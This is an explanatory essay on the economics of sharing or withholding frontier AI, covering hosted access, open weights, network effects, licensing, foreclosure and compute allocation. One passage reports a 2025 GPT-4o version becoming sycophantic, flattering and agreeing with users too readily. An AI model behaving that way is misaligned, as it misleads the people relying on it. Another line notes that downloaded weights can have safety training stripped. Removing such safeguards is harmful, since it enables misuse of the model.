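# When the First Holders of Advanced AI Gain More by Including Others Than by Excluding Them

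## The holder's choice: what can be shared and what sharing costs

One company or state may control an AI system clearly stronger than anyone else's. That company or state, the holder, decides who else benefits. Inclusion means letting an outsider use the system or share in its proceeds, and exclusion means refusing. Inclusion can be good for the world but bad for the holder, or the reverse, so whether it benefits the holder is a separate question.

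A company that has just trained a model about six months ahead of its competitors can keep it for its own staff, share it with a few selected partners, sell hosted access, or release open weights. With hosted access, customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the company's computers. Releasing open weights means putting the model's parameters (the file of numbers that training produced) online for anyone to download. Refusing general release is a realistic option. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public. The company can later change any of these decisions except the release of open weights, because it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

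### Copying a model and running it

Much of the choice depends on a difference between the model and the machines that run it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls a good rival when one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable when its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law, since an owner can protect software by encrypting it or by suing people who copy it. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. A firm can photocopy a design for almost nothing and use it in any number of factories. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, because the skill is tied to a body that can be in only one place at a time.

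Model weights resemble the design, since a second copy costs next to nothing and leaves the first intact. They are excludable while they stay on the holder's servers, but in practice not once strangers have downloaded them. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and energy needed to train and run models, resembles the ability to add, because chip time used for a customer's request is not available for training the holder's next model. Hosted access combines the two. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI models as largely non-rival until computing capacity becomes congested. Until then, one more customer costs the holder little, but after that each new customer displaces another customer or some of the holder's own work.

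The need for compute also limits how much a free download gives away. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls open models "impure public goods", because a frontier model is useless without chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. A country that has the weights of a very large model but no data centre to run them on gains little.

Romer also concluded that a firm needs some power over price, and so must be able to keep people out. The firm pays to develop a design once, however many units it sells, and it would never earn that money back if competition pushed the price down to the cost of serving one more buyer. Selling hosted access therefore includes customers but still depends on exclusion, since the holder can charge them because nobody can get the same thing free.

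### Four things a holder can share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI (compute, data, talent, training methods), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. Access to a finished model can be divided further into access to the weights, use of the model, and use of products built with it, each of which leaves the holder with a different amount of control.

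Sharing the weights gives an outsider the most. The recipient can run the model privately, adapt it to a neglected language, or audit it without asking permission. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit usage, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or shut the model down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that it can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can remove the safety training and pass the modified model on, perhaps without the developer ever knowing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who publish weights still usually withhold the training code and data, so a recipient can modify the model but would struggle to reproduce it.

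A holder can give others more or less access to its model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems reserved for a company's own staff, through hosted access, to full release of weights, data and code. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own material. The holder need not offer its best model. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to hold back their strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained from it.

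A holder can also sell products and keep the model that made them. A drug company with a superb chemistry model might sell the drugs. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a 2026 newsletter commentary, suggests that AI companies may do the same with software, using their best models to build programs that competitors with older models cannot match. Buyers benefit from the model's work but cannot use the model for anything else.

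Proceeds are money, in the form of a share of profits, equity in the company, or payments through a public fund. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, which Dennis and colleagues count as its advantage over access or chips. Cash appeals to the holder because transferring it gives away no AI capability, unless the recipient uses the money to buy some.

### Users and potential rivals

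How much a holder loses by sharing AI depends at least as much on who receives it as on what is shared. A hospital that uses a model to read scans is a user, while a competing AI developer, or a state with its own AI programme and an army, is a potential rival.

Users pay fees, and they may also make the system more valuable to other users, which is called a network effect. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) use the telephone as an example of a direct effect, since a phone is more useful when more people have one. Their example of an indirect effect is the personal computer, since software firms write for popular machines. In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the product's value to that buyer by itself and v(y) is the value added by a network the buyer expects to have y members. The function v rises with y at a decreasing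 rate, so the thousandth member adds more value than the millionth. An AI model could benefit from the indirect effect if outside firms write many tools for it because many customers already use it.

Data create a related loop, in which more users generate more data, the data improve the model, and the better model draws more users. It is uncertain how much a holder can rely on these effects. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists data feedback among the features of the market for models but lists network effects under applications. If that is right, a holder that only sells model access to app makers may find that the network forms around somebody else's app. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, which is that AI agents can fill an empty marketplace with listings and content at almost no cost, or help real buyers and sellers move elsewhere.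 A newcomer with enough compute could then match a network lead that took years to build. On this account, network effects last only where participation is hard both to fake and to move.

Rivals can reduce the holder's profit by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities, or by using the holder's system to build competing products faster. Economists call this fall in profit rent dissipation.

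An outsider can be both a user and a rival. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how Cursor builds its coding tool on models from several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell such models, but they also sell their own coding tools. Serving a customer like Cursor brings in revenue, and the know-how the customer gains in adapting one family of models makes it cheaper to stay with that family. But serving it also strengthens a competitor. A holder that doesn't want to refuse access can limit it in other ways. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) observes that a provider can vary speed, reliability and place in the queue, that outsiders have trouble detecting this, and that the provider can usually cite limited capacity or safety as the reason. A rival may therefore have formal access without having equal terms.

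For some goods, a rival's gain is the holder's loss even when no money changes hands. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday while others get six than two weeks while others get one. Housing is therefore a positional good, meaning that people value having more of it than others do. Holiday time is much less positional. Frank also gives the example of armaments, where a country that falls behind could lose its independence. AI yields goods of both kinds. A patient cured by an AI-designed drug is no worse off when a foreign patient takes it too. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race to build AI far beyond human ability, calls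 military advantage "necessarily relative". A state that shares a military system with an adversary gives up the advantage that made the system valuable.

Finally, the price an outsider will pay depends on its outside option, the best alternative it has if the holder refuses access. This might be a weaker model that a hospital can download free, or a national programme for a large state. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, shows that an outside option often has no effect on the price. A seller who values her house at £50,000 and an equally patient buyer who values it at £70,000 settle at £60,000. A standing offer of £59,000 from someone else doesn't change that price, because the seller would never take it, but an offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000. Similarly, a free model lowers the holder's fee only if the hospital would do better with it than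 under the deal it would otherwise get.

### Whose interest counts

Managers, shareholders and a government can each have a say in the holder's choice, and they may rank the options differently. The discussion so far has simplified this by treating the holder as a single decision-maker.

CNAS lists four markets for an AI company: businesses, consumers, governments, and the company's own internal use, which earns revenue only indirectly. Managers have a reason to favour internal use if they think the model will speed up their own research. Investors may want revenue sooner. One startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that AI labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show revenue growth to get it. Shareholders who push for sales may still oppose open weights, which earn no access fees. Dennis and colleagues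 also expect shareholders to resist giving away a share of profits.

A government collects only taxes on the company's fees, and it has to deal with harms that the company doesn't pay for. According to CNAS, the US government's interests include spreading useful AI while limiting misuse, ensuring that systems are reliable, and staying ahead of other countries. These interests conflict, because selling widely abroad ties other countries to American technology, while keeping most advanced chips at home protects the US lead. So a government might want to give an ally access at a price no company would accept, and forbid a sale that shareholders would welcome.

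### Adding up the terms

The gains and costs fit into one line of bookkeeping. Including an outsider pays when:

**fees + network gains + retaliation avoided > compute given up + profits lost to imitation + added threat**

This rule is a way to organise the comparison, not a published theorem. Each term is the difference between including and excluding the same outsider, over the same period and in the same currency. The table applies the rule to a holder considering whether to sell a large software company a year of hosted access. The case and its figures, in millions of dollars, are invented.

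| Term | What it counts | At first | When chips are worth more in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | What the outsider pays | 100 | 100 |
| Network gains | Extra value to the holder's other users | 15 | 15 |
| Retaliation avoided | Harm the outsider would do if refused, such as funding a competitor | 5 | 5 |
| Compute given up | What the same chips would earn in their best other use | 60 | 110 |
| Profits lost to imitation | Sales lost to copies and competing products | 20 | 20 |
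| Added threat | Expected harm from what the outsider could newly do | 10 | 10 |
| **Net gain from inclusion** | | **+30** | **−20** |

At first the gains come to 120 and the costs to 90, so the holder sells. Then its models become good enough to do AI research, which makes the same chips worth 110 in its own laboratory, and it keeps them, though nothing about the customer has changed. The choice flips when the compute is worth 90. A jump of this size is easy to imagine, since one of the interviewed researchers guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the value of the compute given up would be close to zero, and the case for selling would be much stronger.

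The retaliation term matters more for states than for companies. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer competitor states limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They add that such programmes would face greater political and security difficulties than sharing with other countries. In the rule, this means that the threat entry grows along with the retaliation entry.

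A holder that offers hosted access can recalculate its net gain every year and stop when it turns negative. Before releasing open weights, it has to count imitation and threat over the model's whole useful life, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Each gain or loss is measured against excluding the recipient, so several of them shrink at once if the recipient has a good alternative. If the software company could download a nearly equal model, refusing it access would prevent little imitation or harm, but the holder couldn't charge it much either.

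The threat term is the hardest to estimate because, unlike fees, which are billed, it rests on a guess about unlikely events that would do enormous harm. Some governments may believe that no payment could make up for losing the ability to deter an attack. For them the threat term has no finite value, so the sum cannot favour inclusion.

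## Economic theory: network effects, licensing and why a monopolist may invite rivals

In the invented example of the software company, the holder gained $15 million from network effects, less than it lost to imitation. Network effects can be far stronger than that, strong enough for a monopolist to earn more by giving a competitor its technology for free than by keeping the market to itself. Economides (1995) worked out the conditions for this in *Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter*.

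One of the paper's examples is IBM, which in April 1987 announced a new internal connection for personal computers, the Micro Channel Architecture, as an exclusive feature of its own machines. Few other firms made add-on boards that fitted it, and for 18 months the design had trouble winning acceptance. In 1989 IBM said it would license the design for free, which let competitors into a product line it could have kept to itself. Economides also mentions Sony, whose Betamax video recorders might have survived in the United States if Sony had licensed the format freely. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. The competing VHS format also recorded for longer than Betamax, so licensing was not the only difference.

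### Inviting a competitor as a promise of high output

A simple version of the argument starts from the price that buyers will pay:

**P = A + eS − Q**

Here Q is total sales, S is the total sales buyers expect, and A is the most any buyer would pay if there were no network. The network effect, e, is the amount each additional expected sale adds to what every buyer will pay. Production costs nothing, and n identical firms each choose how much to sell, taking buyers' expectations as given. In equilibrium those expectations are correct, so S equals Q.

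A firm that sells q units earns q(A + eS − Q), and it earns most when A + eS − Q = q. Putting S = Q = nq into that condition gives q = A / (1 + n(1 − e)). Price equals q as well, so each firm's profit is:

**A² / (1 + n(1 − e))²**

If e is below 1, the denominator grows as firms enter, and each firm earns less. If e is above 1, the denominator shrinks and each firm earns more. The table shows both cases for A = 12.

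| Network effect (e) | Firms | Total sales | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 400 |

With the stronger network effect, the first firm earns more even though the second firm takes half the market, because the market grows from 15 units to 40 and the price rises.

The monopolist cannot credibly promise to sell 40 units by itself. If buyers expected 40, they would pay up to 60 for the first unit, and the monopolist would do best by selling only 30 units at a price of 30. Buyers can foresee this, but if they expect 30, the monopolist will sell 24, and expectations keep falling until they reach 15. Inviting a rival makes the higher output credible. When each firm knows that the other will sell 20, its own best choice is also 20, so buyers can safely expect 40. A monopolist that could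 commit to 40 units in some other way, such as through an enforceable contract, would not need the rival and would earn 800.

A network effect above 1 cannot last as a product spreads. Finding one more buyer requires a price cut of 1, but the extra sale raises what everyone will pay by more than 1, so price and sales would rise together without limit. In the formula, a fifth firm at e = 1.2 makes the denominator zero. Economides rules this out by assuming that the effect eventually falls below 1. If the effect were 1.2 for each of the first 50 sales and zero after that, two firms would still earn 400 each, but a third would reduce each firm's profit to 324, so a monopolist would invite only one rival.

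The condition is easier to meet if the holder keeps a head start. In Economides's main model, the original monopolist chooses its output first and the others respond. Inviting a first rival then raises the holder's profit if e is above about 0.74. At e = 0.8 and A = 12, the holder earns 100 alone, 112.5 with one rival and 108 with two. For firms that choose output at the same time, the published version, Economides (1996), gives a threshold of (n − 1)/n. This doesn't follow from the paper's own profit formula, under which an invitation raises profit only if e is above 1. The stated threshold would be zero for a monopolist, yet the table shows a monopolist's profit falling after an invitation at e = 0.5.

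With a head start and e = 0.5, the holder's profit is 64 without licensing, 46 with a free licence, and 68 with a royalty of about 5.6 on each unit the rival sells. With e above 1, the holder would earn most by paying the rival a subsidy for each unit. Hosted access to an AI model resembles the royalty case, since the holder collects a fee every time the customer uses the model. That makes inclusion profitable at levels of e where releasing the weights for free would reduce the holder's profit, although the gain here is small and would vanish if the rival learned to do without the licence.

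### Whether rivals share one network

So far, every sale by the rival has also made the holder's product more valuable. This is true when two firms sell compatible recorders, but not when each firm has its own network. With separate networks, each of n equal firms in the same linear example earns A² / (n + 1 − e)². At e = 1.2, a second firm then cuts the first firm's profit from 225 to about 44, whereas a compatible second firm raised it to 400.

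Amir, Evstigneev and Gama, in *Oligopoly with network effects*, study the two kinds of market in a more general model. When firms share a network, additional firms make it easier to launch a product that is worthless without other users. When each firm has its own incompatible network, additional firms make a successful launch less likely, so a monopolist has the best chance. *Entry and mergers in oligopoly with firm-specific network effects* adds that entry can still raise profit per firm when networks are separate, though such results tend to need strong network effects.

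An AI holder may or may not share a network with the companies it lets into the market. A licensee that runs the holder's own model does share its network, because a tool written for one company's service will usually work with the other's. A competitor with a different model may need different tools. Data from use stay with the company that served the customer, unless the companies agree otherwise. If those data improve the model, the holder has a reason to win customers itself rather than pass them to a rival.

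### How strong network effects are in AI

Much depends, then, on how large e is for AI, and nobody seems to have measured it. Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Narechania bases this in part on the claim that the first product on the market starts the data loop before any competitor can. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this loop is weak.

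Social networks have the same direct effect as telephones, but Goldstein and Salib argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a contract gains little from other people using it. Data from use can improve the model somewhat, but they expect diminishing returns and, past some point, harm. Their example is a 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. They take this as a sign of too much training on user preferences.

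Their main argument concerns how developers now improve models. Until late 2024, progress came mostly from training on more human writing. Since then, reinforcement learning has become the most important method. A model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. The supply of good problems and virtual environments limits this method, but engineers can build both without customers.

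This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary chat logs give a leader much protection. The argument is weaker for AI agents that carry out long tasks inside companies, because a record of where an agent failed in a real accounts department could be hard to reproduce in a simulated one. Goldstein and Salib accept that such data could matter again. They imagine a model that learns electrical work by directing a person over video, but note that the developer might well have to pay that person, who would hardly be an ordinary user.

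Proponents of the opposing view often assume what they need to show. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a powerful loop between data and users that can tip the market towards one firm. But they model a firm's stock of data as a direct function of its number of users, and do not measure how much the extra data improve anything.

The indirect network effect, which comes from complementary products, looks more promising. Economides shows that the same mathematics applies to these products, such as add-on boards for IBM's computers. For an AI model, the equivalents would be testing tools, specialised applications and connectors to company databases. Goldstein and Salib concentrate on data and say little about complementary products.

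Even if the network effect is strong, it mostly gives a holder reason to include toolmakers. The holder can publish a stable interface and let thousands of firms build on it without licensing the model to a competing seller. It would have reason to invite a competitor if toolmakers feared that a single seller would keep the market small, or if a rival standard were about to attract them, as VHS attracted film distributors. A company with a large lead and many customers faces neither problem, so it would need a reason other than the size of the network to invite a rival.

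### A second supplier as protection for buyers

A monopolist may also need a competitor to reassure customers who fear future price increases. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider buyers who must pay a setup cost before using a new product. Once they have paid it, they depend on the seller, which cannot guarantee that it will keep prices low. Licensing a second supplier, known as second-sourcing, solves this by ensuring that the seller will face competition later.

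Suppose a hospital would have to spend 60 to rebuild its records system around an AI model, and using the model would then be worth 100. Once the hospital has spent the 60, a monopolist could charge it almost 100. The hospital foresees a loss and never starts, so the monopolist earns nothing. If a second supplier would later hold the price down to 30, the hospital would gain 10 and go ahead with the project. The two suppliers would then share the 30. In Farrell and Gallini's account, the competition arrives with a delay, so the original seller is alone in the market while buyers are adopting the product.

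When the setup cost is small, Farrell and Gallini find that the monopolist can usually earn just as much without any commitment on price. An introductory discount might be enough to win over a customer who has to spend 5, but a customer who has to retrain its staff and replace its software needs more reassurance. Economides cites Andrea Shepard's 1987 argument that second-sourcing can also commit a seller to high quality. Quality could matter as much as price to an AI customer, since the seller might slow the service down or withdraw the version the customer built its product on.

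Many AI customers already have some of this protection without a licence from the leader, because several developers compete on price, which gives buyers less reason to fear being trapped. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's price for a million input tokens (short pieces of text) fell from $10 for o3 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in about eight months. Buyers can still be trapped when only one holder's system can do a task, and a holder with a clear lead makes its highest profits on such tasks.

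A second supplier reassures buyers only if the holder cannot shut it down. A company that resells hosted access can't offer this reassurance, because it would lose its own supply just when its customers needed it. The second supplier would need a copy of the weights and the right to run them for as long as customers depended on the system, which exposes the holder to a risk of imitation that hosted access avoids. A long contract with a fixed price and a guaranteed standard of service may protect a buyer nearly as well, with less risk to the holder. Second-sourcing therefore seems most useful where courts cannot enforce such a contract, or where the buyer is a foreign government that doesn't trust the courts to enforce it.

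### Licence revenue against rent dissipation

Firms usually license technology for a simpler reason, which is to earn the fee. Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, ask why established firms so often license technology to potential competitors. Fosfuri (2006) weighs a revenue effect (licence payments minus the cost of arranging the deal) against rent dissipation, which the paper calls profit dissipation.

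A lone holder bears all of that loss. In the earlier market with A = 12 and no network effect, a monopolist earns 36. If it licensed one equal competitor, each firm would earn 16. Even a fee that took all of the competitor's profit would bring the holder's total to only 32, so it refuses to license.

Now suppose that two holders already compete and earn 16 each. If one of them licenses a third firm, all three earn 9, and the licensor also collects the newcomer's 9 as a fee, for a total of 18. Licensing is profitable because the licensor keeps the whole fee while the other holder bears part of the lost profit. The other holder can then raise its own earnings from 9 by selling a licence too. With four firms in the market, each holder ends up with about 11.5, less than the 16 it would have earned if neither had licensed. In Arora and Fosfuri's model, too, competition between holders leads them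 to license even when their joint profits would be higher if nobody did.

The number of holders therefore matters, and it depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly. Narechania's other argument for a natural monopoly is that training a model costs a great deal while answering one more question costs little, so the largest firm will have the lowest average cost. Goldstein and Salib reply that the training cost should be compared with the size of the market. They set a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 against the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. They also point to fast followers. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and by late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. As Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, that figure leaves out the research behind V3, but it shows how little a repeat might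 cost once the method was known. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion run would cost $125 million two years later.

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies at the frontier, with open models about six months behind. A developer that refuses to supply a coding-tool company therefore mainly loses the fee to one of the other three. As one company pulls further ahead, it becomes more like the lone holder in the example, and the pressure to license weakens. The theory thus predicts less sharing just as the system becomes more valuable to outsiders. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market will settle for "good enough" models that many firms can supply, so it is hard to say how much pressure to license a future leader will face.

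Arora and Fosfuri predict that licensing also falls as products become more distinct, because a licensee then competes most closely with its own licensor. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer the manner of Anthropic's Claude while others prefer ChatGPT, which they count as a reason to expect several firms to survive. Given these preferences, a company selling a copy of Claude would take more customers from Anthropic than from OpenAI. A licensor loses much less when the licensee works in a market the licensor has no plans to enter, such as reading medical scans.

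Data on ordinary licensing partly fit this picture. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden* finds that when firms license valuable technology, their market share tends to grow more slowly afterwards, and that they try to make up for this with stricter payment terms, such as a guaranteed minimum. The licence may not cause the slower growth, since a firm that already expects to lose market share has good reason to license its technology while it can.

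### When a monopolist has no reason to exclude, and three exceptions

All of this concerns outsiders who sell the same thing as the holder, but many outsiders use the model as an input to something else. According to an old argument, a monopolist of an input can collect all the available profit through the price it charges, so it gains nothing by shutting these outsiders out.

Suppose clients will pay 100 for a legal research service built on the holder's model, and running the service costs 40 apart from access to the model. If many firms compete to offer the service, the holder can charge them 60 for access, and competition leaves them with no profit. If the holder excludes them and offers the service itself at the same running cost, it also earns 60. There is only one monopoly profit, and the holder can take it by selling either access or the service. If outside firms understand lawyers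 better and can run the service for 30, the holder can charge them 70, so excluding them would cost it 10 per client.

The argument gives a holder good reason to sell access to specialists. It also supports the view that a merger between a supplier and its customer leaves the supplier's monopoly power unchanged, which *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) attributes to some commentators. However, Hart and Tirole and others found cases where exclusion is profitable. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines foreclosure as a firm's use of market power in one market to restrict output in another.

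One such case arises when the holder cannot promise to limit its later sales. Suppose the final market again has A = 12, with no network effect and two competing firms that need the input. The holder would like them to sell 6 units in total at a price of 6, for a profit of 36, so it offers each firm 3 units for 18. Once the first firm has bought, the holder can privately sell the second firm 4.5 units for about 20. That lowers the final price to 4.5 and the value of the first firm's units to 13.5. Knowing this, the first firm won't pay 18. If each buyer expects the other to get a private deal, they settle at 4 units each and the holder collects 32. It can get the full 36 by dealing with only one firm, or by buying one of them and refusing to supply the other. *Vertical Mergers and Market Foreclosure* similarly describes integration as a way for a supplier to exploit more fully the power it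 already has.

This is the reverse of the problem in Economides's model, where the monopolist suffers because it cannot commit to selling a lot. An AI holder could face either problem. Toolmakers want assurance that the model will spread widely. A bank that pays for an edge in trading wants assurance that other banks will not have the same system next month, and it will pay much less without that assurance. An exclusive partnership solves the bank's problem by excluding the other banks. A public price list helps against secret discounts, though not against hidden differences in speed or priority. A shortage of computing power would also help, since a holder with no spare chips cannot secretly serve another bank.

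Price regulation creates another exception. If a regulator capped the price of access at 20 in the legal example, the holder would earn 20 by supplying a competing service and 60 by running its own. It would then have an incentive to refuse outsiders or give them slow, unreliable access. Narechania and Sitaraman have suggested that governments consider regulating AI companies' prices as they regulate utilities' prices. Goldstein and Salib object mainly that this would slow innovation. The incentive to exclude is a separate problem. To address it, a price cap would need to come with a duty to supply outsiders on equal terms, which is a form of compulsory licensing.

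The most important exception for AI is probably the customer who may become a rival. The argument for a single monopoly profit depends on the holder's control of the input being permanent. But a coding company that buys access may use the revenue and experience to train its own model, or it may distil the holder's. Suppose that serving this customer earns the holder 5 a year more than doing the work itself. In the market with A = 12, a new rival would cut the holder's profit from 36 to 16, a loss of 20 a year. Exclusion is then more profitable if serving the customer raises the chance of such a rival by more than 25 percentage points. If followers will match the model within six months whatever the holder does, refusing one customer protects very little profit, and the holder might as well take the fee. If the customer is the only outsider able to catch up, refusing it could protect the holder's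 profit for years.

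## Economic theory: scarce compute and the choice to sell AI or keep it

Serving a customer uses the holder's chips, even if that customer will never compete with the holder. If those chips are scarce, the holder might stop selling its best model simply because it has a more valuable use for them.

### How much compute to sell

A holder with a fixed amount of compute gains most by selling units until the last one it keeps is worth as much to it as the market price. Suppose it has 100 units and customers will pay 1 for each. Once it is using x units internally, another is worth 40/(1 + x) to it. This value falls as x rises because the holder runs its most promising experiments first. Setting 40/(1 + x) equal to 1 gives x = 39, so the holder keeps 39 units and sells 61. This split is worth about 209, compared with 185 if it kept everything and 100 if it sold everything.

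The table shows what happens when the model becomes more useful in the holder's own laboratory, or when the price changes.

| Value of another internal unit | Price | Units kept | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/(1 + x) | 1 | 39 | 61 |
| 80/(1 + x) | 1 | 79 | 21 |
| 120/(1 + x) | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 120/(1 + x) | 3 | 39 | 61 |
| 80/(1 + x) | 0.8 | 99 | 1 |

If the internal value of a unit is 120/(1 + x), even the last of the 100 units is worth about 1.19 to the holder, which is more than any customer will pay, so the holder sells none. But if customers will also pay three times as much, the holder sells 61 units again. A better model is usually worth more to both the holder and its customers, so sales stop only if its internal value grows much faster than the price customers will pay.

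AI that does AI research could have this effect, because it improves everything the company will later sell. Ten of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* raised the trade-off between research and customers. In *Living One Model Ahead*, the newsletter writer Liberty (2026) summarises figures OpenAI has published on its own use. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000. This is roughly the revenue OpenAI gives up per researcher if it could have sold the same capacity, and it is probably less than the researcher's pay.

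AI-driven research still used a small part of Anthropic's research compute in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate of about 12% for one week. Anthropic expects to do much more of this research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of the business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

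### Crowding and the theory of clubs

The economist James Buchanan analysed a similar problem in 1965 in his theory of clubs, which are groups that share something they can close to outsiders, such as a swimming pool. Essential Scholars (2023) explains in an introduction to Buchanan's work that more members lower the cost per member, but a new member leaves the others better off only up to some point.

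Suppose a pool costs 400 a year and each member loses 1 to crowding for every person in the club. With 10 members, each pays 40 and loses 10 to crowding, for a total of 50. With 20 members the total is 40, and with 40 members it is 50 again, so the club does best with 20 members. The members could also build a larger pool, and in Buchanan's theory the best pool size and the best number of members depend on each other.

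More users can share the cost of training a model, just as more members can share the cost of the pool, and a shortage of chips causes the crowding. But an AI company doesn't need to limit the number of its users, because it charges them for each use. A higher price discourages someone who runs a thousand agents all night far more than someone who asks one question a day. Unlike club members, the company's customers have no vote, so it can stop selling access to the public if its own use of the model becomes valuable enough.

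Safety can be a reason to sell less AI, independent of profit, because safety research needs the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A regulator wants more safety research and must decide which of the other two should give up chips for it. Taking them from capability research delays the finished technology, which is a large loss if that technology would serve customers much better. If the value of finishing is above a certain threshold, it is therefore better to take the chips from customers. In one calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and taking compute from customers early on reduces it to 51%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research works.

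### Advantages that more chips cannot restore

A larger data centre eases a shortage of computing power, but it doesn't preserve an advantage that loses value as more people have it, such as a method for spotting mispriced shares. If only one fund knows that a share is underpriced, it can buy slowly and collect most of the difference between the price and the share's value. If five funds know, they bid the price up almost at once, so much of the gain goes to the sellers and the five together earn less than the one fund would have.

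This is a reason to have few users, but the holder need not be one of them, since it could license its model exclusively to one fund. The holder earns more by trading for itself if it can trade about as well as the fund, or if the fund would not believe a promise of exclusivity. The same reasoning applies to software, where a customer could use a powerful coding model to build the product that the holder was planning to sell.

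Distillation gives the holder another reason to keep its model. One interviewed researcher cited it as one reason to expect companies to hold back their strongest models. In the sell-or-keep rule, this risk has the same effect as a lower price. Suppose each unit sold costs the holder 0.5 in later profits lost to copies, so that a sale at 1 is worth only 0.5. With an internal value of 40/(1 + x), the holder now keeps 79 units instead of 39, the same number it would keep if the internal value had doubled.

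A holder that could recognise the copiers would refuse them and still sell 61 units to everyone else. So distillation reduces sales to ordinary customers only when the holder cannot tell them apart from copiers. Screening is imperfect. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, and the share due to distillation may be small. A company can also make its outputs less useful to copy, as OpenAI has done by hiding the full reasoning its models write before answering.

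A follower can benefit from the leader's model without copying it, by using it as a research assistant. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to build a seventh and the seventh to build an eighth. A follower with access to the eighth can use it to build a ninth without having paid to develop the earlier ones. An early lead in automated research might then be worth much less than it seems, unless the leader keeps the model to itself for a while.

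How much the leader gains by delaying a model's release depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose two companies have equal staff and chips, and each would need 12 months to build the next model with older tools, or 6 months with the leader's new model. If the leader never releases the new model, it finishes the next one 6 months before the follower. If it releases the new model after 3 months, the follower has done a quarter of the work and needs another 4.5 months, so it finishes 1.5 months after the leader. Liberty puts the general question as whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". A leader could also release the model but ration its use, so that no competitor could run enough copies to speed up a whole research programme.

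### Whether a narrow lead favours hoarding

In July 2026 Big Technology argued that a company with a narrow lead has more reason to hoard its best model than one with a long lead. When only one or two companies are far ahead, they can sell access at a large markup. When five to seven are close together, competition pushes down the price of access, and most of the profit goes to whoever has the best products. A company slightly ahead might then earn more by keeping its best model to build its own products.

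The sell-or-keep rule supports part of this argument. In the table, when another internal unit is worth 80/(1 + x), a price cut from 1 to 0.8 reduces sales from 21 units to 1. Prices have been falling. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. An hour of chip time may not have earned less, though, because a more efficient model can answer more requests per hour.

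Arora and Fosfuri's theory of licensing instead favors selling when competitors are close, since a company that refuses a customer then mainly loses the fee. A narrow lead also limits what a company can earn by keeping its model to itself, because products built on competitors' nearly equal models should be nearly as good. Big Technology's argument therefore holds only if the advantage in products lasts longer than the advantage in models.

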